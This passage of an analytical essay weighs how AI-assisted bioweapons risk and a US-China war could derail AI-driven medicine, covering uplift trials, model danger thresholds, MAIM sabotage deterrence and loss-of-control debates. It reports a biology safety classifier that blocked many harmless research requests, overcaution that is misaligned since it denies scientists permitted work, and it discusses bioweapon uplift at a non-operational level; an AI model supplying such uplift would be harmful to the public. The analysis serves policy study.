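| Anthropic, Claude 4 models, 2025 | Small planning trial | Uplift of 2.53 times with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Virology planning trial | Mean scores from 0.27 without the model to 0.68; 4.3 critical failures per person, against 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6 |

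Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models of mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The planning trials fit that description if success means a good score. But a plan that scores two and a half times as high isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work, because one mistake can make an otherwise correct plan fail.

The company Reflection used a narrower design for its Beam model in November 2026. Novices had five hours to plan how a laboratory might reconstruct a dangerous virus, and graders checked each plan for 14 necessary elements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that such a trial cannot measure laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plan would work. The comparison group used a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet alone. That is a sensible way to test whether one more release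 adds to the danger, but if every company compares its model with the last one released, each can find a small difference while the total danger keeps rising.

### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

The laboratory trial measured whether people could do the work, not just find the right answer as in the desk studies. Knowing the answer helps less than it seems to when the work also takes practised manual skill. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because they could watch someone else do the work. The models also made mistakes that a novice couldn't catch. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate.

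Many people didn't get the best out of the models, either. Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone often did better than a novice using the same models. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

The laboratory result is also less certain than "no significant difference" suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have come out ahead. Based on the pooled estimate, a fourfold gain in the laboratory is unlikely, but a twofold gain is possible. On that reading, the two studies are consistent with mid-2025 models giving novices much more knowledge and a little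 more practical success.

A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, did the tasks separately, and didn't have to hide their work or release anything. But they could use AI only during the sessions, had to stop after eight weeks, and worked alone. Their models are now more than a year old and lacked the specialised biology tools that have come out since.

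The trial is even weaker evidence about attackers who aren't novices. Chan and colleagues argue that a group can act on better information more easily than a loner because its members can pool skills and equipment. A laboratory insider can already get past many of the checks. States gain relatively less because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

Practical skill may also stop being a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who successfully edited genes with an AI assistant, and a robot that correctly assembled DNA from instructions written by an OpenAI model. They also cite critics who think people have long overstated the importance of hands-on knowledge. Powerful AI could also run laboratory equipment, so a trial with 2025 chatbots offers little reassurance about the world in which Amodei expects the cures to arrive.

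Anthropic defines two levels of danger. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 has reached the first level but treats it as if it has, and judges that it hasn't reached the second. Biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. They found that its answers contained few new ideas and some guessed figures, and understated real obstacles until challenged. When Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a new agent with the model's help, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible.

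Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, agreed in November that the next version, Mythos 5.2, also falls short of the second level. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would cross it, and doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in advance. The first complaint is fair, because outsiders can't check the decision without knowing the threshold.

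### Would anybody have the patience?

Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about AI-assisted biological attacks, though he rarely hears it, is that even if a model can help with an attack, the people who most need the help may never ask for it. Most of them are disturbed and act unpredictably. The work would take months, and most of them lack the patience. An infectious disease could also kill the attacker, is hard to aim at a chosen enemy, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that attract many violent people.

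He replies that this protection is flimsy. Motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown patience before. Even an extremely rare motive can turn up once among millions of people over several years. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the objection matters. Suppose that a billion people use capable models, that one in ten million wants to kill at random, and that one in twenty of those would keep working on an attack for months. If that leads to five serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years is about 40%. If only one in two hundred would keep working, it falls to about 5%. So impatience could greatly reduce the risk, and Amodei's reply doesn't cancel that effect, but 5% is still a high chance for an event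 that could kill millions.

His example of the hijackers partly supports the opposing view. They were patient, but they chose a spectacular attack on particular buildings, which isn't possible with a disease. Aum Shinrikyo is a better example for his argument, because the cult spent years trying to make biological weapons and failed for lack of skill.

The objection also gets weaker as AI improves, because powerful AI could take over much of the tedious planning that an impatient person would abandon. The attacker would still have to do the physical work or find someone else to do it.

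### The same skills make the medicines

A developer can't simply remove the dangerous part of biology from a model and keep the cures. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples to explain why a dangerous request can look like ordinary research. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed within hours to list tens of thousands of possible poisons.

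Defensive work needs these skills too. Anthropic had five teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the AI model. This is very good news for a country with few specialists, but it also raises the fear that an attacker with none could benefit in the same way.

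Developers therefore restrict what the public can do with their models and vet people who want more access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in mid-2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. A classifier, a small AI system that checks for dangerous content, passed these questions to an older, less capable model. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), users reported that harmless requests triggered the classifier and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these interruptions by about 85%. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

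Scientists can apply for the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company recently expanded its programme for vetting them. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI offers its specialised biology model only to selected organisations that work on human health and have strong security. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with good aims.

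The cost to medicine is hard to put a number on. The 85% shows how much of the original blocking Anthropic could do without, but it doesn't count the experiments that scientists delayed or dropped. Amodei puts the price of running the classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of serving some models, which is a cost to the company rather than to research. Large drug companies can probably get through the vetting, so the restrictions may slow the biggest discoveries only a little. A small laboratory in a poor country, with no security officer and no contract with an AI company, is likely to lose more. (Any such restriction also keeps power with the companies that decide who gets in.)

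Looser access would help that laboratory, but it would also help attackers. Many specialised biology tools are already beyond anyone's control. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools that reviewers classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anybody can copy and alter them. The developers of Evo 2, an open model, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability.

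### What a pandemic does to the five steps

COVID-19 shows how a new disease, whatever its origin, can disrupt the chain from discovery to use. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund put the lost output from 2020 through 2024 at $13.8 trillion, or roughly 3% of world output over those years.

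Scientific discovery held up best during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many laboratories closed, but scientists designed vaccines very quickly and showed that the mRNA method worked. A deliberate attack could do more harm to discovery, because governments might respond by restricting research. In May 2025 President Trump halted federal funding for some risky work on pathogens, and the White House cited its belief that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory accident. If investigators traced an attack to an AI model, governments would have a much stronger reason to shut down the models that were supposed to find cures.

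Drug testing suffered immediately. Medidata, a company that runs software for clinical trials, found that the average trial site enrolled 65% fewer new patients in March 2020 than a year earlier. Trials of cancer and heart drugs need people to come to hospitals, and the AI that designed the drug could do little to help when a pandemic made people reluctant to visit them.

In the spring of 2021 India held back vaccine doses that other countries were counting on, to try to protect its own people first. Indian factories are also due to make the cheap versions of lenacapavir, so a similar decision could leave patients in many African countries without their next injection.

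Delivery of other health care also got worse. The World Health Organization and UNICEF counted 25 million children who missed at least one dose of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2021, about 6 million more than in 2019. The Global Fund reported that HIV testing, which people need before they can start lenacapavir, fell by 22% in 2020 in the countries where the fund works.

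The gains that came during the COVID-19 pandemic went first to people who could pay. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine against the disease. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020, the opposite of the economic growth Amodei hopes for.

An engineered disease could be milder than COVID-19 or far worse. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the people it infected in most countries, and nurses, drivers and power station workers mostly kept going to work. If a disease killed so many of these workers that the rest stayed at home, the losses would grow much faster than the death toll.

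### Defences, and whether they would come in time

Outside the AI companies, the earliest point at which an attack can be stopped is when someone orders DNA. A design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into a physical molecule, and many laboratories buy their DNA from specialised firms. These firms can check each order for known dangers and verify who is buying. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 firms filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no federal law required American firms to screen orders. A 2024 government framework applied to buyers with federal research money, and the May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can produce dangerous sequences that look unfamiliar, so screeners will need to judge what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

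California and New York require the largest AI developers to disclose safety practices, but Amodei pointed out in January that nothing obliged companies to keep the classifiers that act as safeguards in their models. A company could save money by switching the classifiers off, and its rivals would then be under pressure to do the same.

In June, Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks, including biological weapons. He would let either a public agency or licensed private firms do the testing, and the government could block the release of any model that failed. He compares this to how regulators treat aeroplanes. It was still a proposal in November.

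A testing law would have to specify which evidence counts. Written tests are fast, but the best models already outscore virologists on them, so a limit set at expert level would block almost every model. Laboratory trials measure the real danger more closely but take too long. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later. Two of the companies released new models while the trial was running. A workable law would probably use quick tests to decide which safeguards a model needs at release, and slower trials to tighten or loosen them afterwards.

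The remaining defences limit the damage once a disease is spreading. Health agencies can test sewage and patients for unfamiliar germs. Building owners can filter the air or disinfect it with far-ultraviolet light, which still needs development. Companies can design vaccines and treatments quickly, and prepare some in advance for the most likely agents. In the United States these defences depend mostly on public budgets and voluntary spending, and no general federal rule requires ordinary offices or schools to clean their air against an attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives vetted defenders access to the company's biology model, which could give them a head start over attackers who have to wait for a similar model.

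Amodei expects only limited help from these defences because a disease spreads by itself, while the response has to reach huge numbers of people quickly. COVID-19 supports his view. About 10 million of the 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 came in 2021, after regulators had cleared the first vaccines. An AI that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would have saved many of the people who died in 2020, but most of the deaths came when vaccines existed but had not yet reached everyone.

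An attacker also faces fewer steps than a drug company. A vaccine has to be tested, approved, manufactured and given by nurses, while an attacker needs no approval and doesn't care about side effects. As of April 2026, no drug designed entirely by AI had completed the last large stage of trials, according to Axios. If AI helps both sides equally at the discovery stage, the attacker is likely to be ready first.

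Clean air and early detection have less of this problem because they can work against a disease nobody has seen before. Governments could start installing them now, without waiting for powerful AI, and could have a DNA screening requirement in place even sooner. The outbreak would then be smaller by the time the AI-made vaccines arrived, though making and giving them would still require the factories and clinics that COVID-19 overwhelmed.

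## War between great powers

Governments usually want things they could bargain over, such as territory, trade or influence. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so it is odd that well-informed governments ever start one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the race for superintelligence, starts with this puzzle and gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Suppose the disputed goods are worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The strong country then expects 70 from fighting and the weak one expects 10, so both would prefer any deal that gives the strong country between 70 and 90.

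The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons why governments miss such deals. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it can't credibly reveal. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and real proof would have given away the plan of attack. AI probably makes this problem worse. Companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and a government that demonstrated a new cyberweapon would show its rival which vulnerability to fix.

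The other reason, which is more relevant to a race for powerful AI, is that a state about to become much stronger can't make a binding promise to behave well afterwards.

### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight now, the winner takes the whole prize in both periods. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but will have an 80% chance in the next period, when its AI has matured. So if the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning a total of 2, which gives it an expected 1.4 minus its losses from the fighting.

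The rising state can offer at most the entire first prize, worth 1, for peace today. In the second period it will be strong and will concede only enough to stop the declining state from fighting. If the declining state fought then, it would have a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 1, so the rising state will concede 0.2 minus the costs of a war. For the declining state, peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 minus those costs, while war now is worth 1.4 minus the same costs, so it attacks.

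Both states would have done better if the rising state could have committed to handing over 0.4 in the second period. But no court can enforce that promise, and everyone knows that the rising state will be able to get away with handing over less.

The costs of war cancel out only while they are small. Once they exceed 0.2, a strong rival no longer has to offer anything in the second period. Peace can't get any worse than that, so further costs make only war less attractive.

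| Declining state's cost of war | Value of war now | Best value of peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

When the costs of war are low, the declining state gains by fighting only if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles from one period to the next. If that chance rose from 30% to 55%, peace would give the declining state up to 1.45 minus costs, and the two could strike a deal. Powell (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power underlies the several kinds of broken promise that Fearon described.

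A lead is also much more dangerous if a rival expects it to be permanent rather than temporary. If the prize were at stake ten times instead of twice, the declining state would accept losses of up to 6 out of a total of 10 to fight now, compared with 0.4 out of 2 in the example.

Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders took serious risks in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger. Even a Russia that never attacked could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the survival of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been plainly unenforceable and so not worth making.

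Fearon also considers what happens when striking first brings an advantage. Suppose two equal states would each win 60% of the time if they attacked first and 40% if they waited, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Then only an even split would keep both from attacking, and if the advantage were any larger, no split would. He doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, because leaders before 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. But a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a deal when something else goes wrong, and a cyberattack that blinds the other side's defences would give the attacker such an advantage.

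### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is nuclear weapons. It assumes that the winner collects the prize, but a nuclear exchange between the United States and China would leave little for anyone to collect, and the damage would far exceed anything in the table. Governments have also held back when they had more freedom to act. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and decided against it. States have more often bombed the nuclear projects of countries that couldn't hit back as hard, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

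That is good evidence against a deliberate war, as long as nuclear deterrence itself survives. In January 2026, Amodei explained why he doubts it would survive against a country far ahead in AI. If a government expected its missiles to lose their value in three years, its rival still couldn't safely invade today. But the government would have a strong reason to stop the rival's AI project by some means short of open war, and such means can escalate.

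The model also assumes that both sides know how AI will change the military balance, which nobody knows. If the declining state thinks the rival's chance of winning is equally likely to jump to 80% or stay at 30%, peace is worth up to 1.45 less costs. That is slightly more than war is worth, so the state waits. In this example, uncertainty favours peace only while both governments share it. A leader who became convinced of the worst case would attack, and leaders get their estimates from agencies and companies that have reasons to exaggerate.

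So far the doubt seems real. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr writes that most reports on official thinking in China find no sense that the country will soon be at a profound strategic disadvantage. Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there. Neither government sees itself as the declining state.

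### The entente strategy

Amodei thinks democracies should make sure they pull ahead. Under his entente strategy, a coalition of them secures the supply chain for powerful AI, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition then has robust military superiority, and it offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a wider and wider group of countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too would rather give up the contest and take the benefits than fight a superior opponent.

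He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. He expects this to be very difficult and to require extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance rewards and penalties.

The plan looks worse to China's government, which sees the coalition as the rising state and the carrot as a promise to keep sharing the benefits even once the coalition is strong enough not to need to. Fearon's model gives little reason to trust such a promise, and the word "eternal" gives China more reason to act while it still can. Amodei also hopes that AI tools that dictators can't block will help dissidents overthrow them, so a ruler who accepted the carrot might lose power as a result.

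Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by handing over part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let a neighbour take territory to match their own gains. In the AI race, this would mean sharing chips or models before the lead becomes decisive. The entente strategy instead withholds chips until the adversary gives in, with good reason, since chips that run a hospital's software can also run a weapons laboratory's. Amodei compares the incentive he proposes to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Sharing such technology carried a similar risk, as India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

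The carrot is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast that health benefits will quickly reach the poorest countries, many of which aren't democracies. Eswatini, which received the first African doses of lenacapavir, is an absolute monarchy. Amodei doesn't say that the coalition would withhold medicine from such a country, but he doesn't specify which benefits it would withhold, and benefits that every country receives anyway can't serve as an incentive.

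The MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the strategy would start a race that nobody controls. He says that if the West sprints, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls it a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, both sides lose as soon as either builds an AI it can't control. He thinks companies are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it, and expects an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother.

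Amodei agrees that loss of control is a real risk, but he thinks people who call it inevitable mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, models are psychologically messier than the theory predicts. They pick up humanlike characters from their training text and don't pursue one narrow goal above everything else. This is a fair reply to the claim that loss of control is certain, but Tegmark's case against racing doesn't depend on that claim. If hurrying gives each side even a one-in-ten chance of losing control, racing is a bad choice unless losing the race would be about as terrible as losing control.

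A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought this was the real disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei. Someone who expects permanent dictatorship if the democracies fall behind will accept considerable technical risk to prevent it. Events have since moved Amodei some way towards Tegmark. His September 2026 plan to slow down would have been hard to reconcile with "scaling quickly" two years earlier, though he still wants the democracies to stay in front.

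Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" at full speed, meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and a company would have to quantify the risk before it released anything more powerful. Countries could begin without trusting one another. He thinks such tools would provide nearly everything people want from AI, and that the rest would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

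A twenty-year wait could do more harm than he acknowledges. The century of progress in biology that Amodei envisions within a decade depends on AI that runs research projects by itself, and many patients would die while waiting for it. A limited assistant could also help somebody build an unlimited one, so the standards would have to be enforced in every country with enough chips to build one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

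If governments don't agree on a limit, they may enforce one on each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into dominance. It would spy on the project and covertly sabotage the training of new models, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the datacentres. Each side would know this, so neither would try for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

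In Fearon's terms, sabotage gives the declining state a less damaging option than war, because it can stop the shift in power without fighting over everything in dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage is credible. The best datacentres are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat mainly to deter the use of AI systems to design the next generation of AI without human researchers.

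Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, would go more slowly, and might choose less alarming methods. These effects would be useful, but much weaker than the original name suggests.

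AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises another objection, that governments can't see enough of their rivals' AI development for deterrence to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is obvious, while a datacentre where AI is designing its successor uses electricity much like one where AI is answering customers' questions.

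Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must always be ready to strike first, and he fears that each would watch the other with near-paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better defences could make things worse, because if they blocked hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left.

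Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and keep roughly level in the technology. They would also spread out and protect their datacentres so that a first strike wouldn't work. He calls this arrangement "resilient equilibrium". Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection could instead alarm a rival, because it can look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

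They disagree mainly about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a working weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a leap soon after AI takes over AI research. Wildeford is among the sceptics in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have pointed out that the two countries are probably only months apart. But a few months could be a long lead if progress became fast enough, and by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to build better AI across the industry. Mazarr's case is weaker for cyberweapons, which don't have to be manufactured, but he is probably still right about ships and missiles.

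Even if MAIM works, it could set back the promised benefits of AI, because an attack meant to stop a bid for dominance would also shut down any copies of the model working on cancer research in the same datacentre.

### Datacentres and chips

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed close enough to damage a third site, in Bahrain, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three "availability zones" in the Emirates went offline. Amazon keeps these groups of buildings apart so that one can take over if another fails. This protects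 against a fire or a power cut, but not against an enemy who can hit two at once. The Uptime Institute, which certifies datacentres, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

The attacks disrupted about 60 of Amazon's services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banking and payments also failed, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had chosen one site because Amazon supports the American military. PYMNTS notes that reporters couldn't verify this, and that Microsoft denied a further claim about one of its own datacentres. But the stated reason had some basis. A datacentre that serves both banks and armies is a tempting target, and *Iran struck AWS facilities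 in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military was using Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude.

Iran's attacks on datacentres in the Gulf prove only that these buildings are easy to damage and that governments at war will target them. Iran is not a great power, and the Gulf is within easy reach of its drones. China would find it far harder to bomb a datacentre in Texas, though it might be able to hack one or damage its power supply.

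Chip factories are a greater weakness because so many of the best ones are in one place. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. The main manufacturer, TSMC, has since started production in Arizona, but most of its leading factories are still in Taiwan. A blockade could shut them within weeks without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy and stores only about eleven days' supply of liquefied natural gas, which generates more than two-fifths of its electricity.

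### What a war would do to the five steps

Discovery would continue, because existing chips would keep working and scientists could still use the models they had. But companies couldn't replace or add many chips, and the armed forces would want the ones in service. A government fighting for survival would be unlikely to keep its AI models on Alzheimer's research while the enemy used its own to design weapons. The two sides would also lose access to each other's science. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied a similar loss of access in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). They found that after the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, those who had relied most on foreign research published less and produced fewer ideas that appeared in later patents.

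Drug trials often run in many countries at once, and a war between the United States and China would divide them. Some companies stopped recruiting patients in Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. When war disrupts a trial that has to wait for infections or deaths, the trial loses both time and years of data from the patients who drop out.

A war would disrupt trade and so harm countries that aren't fighting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that about a fifth of the world's seaborne trade by value passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022. India gets most of its imported drug ingredients from China, so a naval blockade could interrupt the supply of generic lenacapavir to patients 10,000 kilometres away. Altman's robots that build robots would be affected even more, because every robot needs chips and minerals from several continents.

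A country far from the fighting could go on delivering goods and services much as before, if it had any to deliver. Sharing would suffer almost everywhere, and some of the damage comes before any war. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for higher defence spending. Donors that cut aid for this reason in peacetime would probably cut it much more in a war.

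### What it would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or some 10% of its annual output. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, China's by almost 17% and America's by nearly 7%. A blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world output. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or military responses. The two firms' figures measure different things and depend on guesses about how long the chip supply would be cut off. Neither firm accounts for the use of nuclear weapons. By Bloomberg's estimate, one year of war would cost the world nearly three-quarters of what COVID-19 cost it over five years.

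*The Price of War* (2024), by Jonathan Federle and co-authors, uses data on interstate wars over about 150 years to measure their economic effects. In countries where a war was fought, output fell by about 30% and inflation rose by about 15 percentage points. Neighbours that stayed out of the war lost around 10% of output within five years, and their inflation rose by about 5 points. Countries far away lost little output, and some gained.

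At the 20% annual growth in Amodei's dream scenario, an economy would recover from a 30% loss in two years, compared with twelve years at an ordinary 3%. Abundance might therefore make recovery from a war much faster, provided the war hadn't destroyed the chips and trade that the fast growth relied on.

A Taiwan war would probably harm Africa and Latin America more than the finding about distant countries suggests, because no earlier war zone made nearly all of something that the whole world's growth depended on. Taiwan's neighbours also matter more than usual, because South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need and Japan supplies many of the chemicals used to make chips.

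### Wars that sped up medicine

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and little came of it for a decade. In February 1941 doctors in Oxford gave penicillin to a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, but the penicillin ran out and he died. Three years later American companies had about 2.3 million doses ready for the invasion of Normandy. The US government had paid for factories, given the companies priority for scarce equipment, and got rival firms to share what they learned.

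Wartime research can also have lasting effects. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) that the American places and technologies that received the most government research money in the Second World War produced more patents for decades afterward.

Wartime programmes such as the one for penicillin are serious counterexamples to the idea that war only destroys, but war helps some steps much more than others. Penicillin was already known, and the wartime work mainly solved the problem of producing it. The war also sped up testing, because doctors had many wounded soldiers with deadly infections and could quickly see whether the drug worked. The armed forces had priority for supplies. American civilians could get penicillin only through a rationing committee until 1945, and most of the world waited longer. The programme also depended on factories that no enemy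 could reach. British scientists had taken their work to the United States partly because Britain was under attack.

A war in the 2030s might speed up vaccines against biological weapons, treatment for wounds, and perhaps robots. It would do less for dementia or diseases of the poor. If powerful AI had already made research cheap, a war would help medicine mainly by bringing money and priority to factories, and governments can provide both in peacetime. In 2020, for example, the American government paid companies to start manufacturing COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished.

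### Where matters stood in late 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI but had put little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

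The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Two years earlier, the White House had published President Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials in either country will find it hard to tell when somebody has broken an unwritten promise, even a sincere one.

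Meanwhile, the United States tightened its controls on chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign datacentres, so they did not need to import them. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires an American licence for chips for datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

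Fearon's model supports arguments both for and against the rule. If China is the rising state, slower Chinese progress makes a sudden shift in power less likely and gives Washington less reason to panic. If the United States is rising, the rule speeds up China's relative decline and gives Beijing more reason to act early. The rule could also make a war over Taiwan less damaging for China, which has less to lose from ruined chip factories if it can't buy their best products or rent them abroad. Amodei's plan to slow down needs controls of this kind, and the model suggests the plan would be safer if the coalition also gave China something of value immediately.

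Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. A ruler could use them on his own people, but between two great powers the main worry is that the weapons could react to each other faster than officials can stop them. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the UN in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even the two-year deadline falls in late 2028, and on Amodei's shorter estimate powerful AI would already exist by then.

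## Coups and other seizures of power

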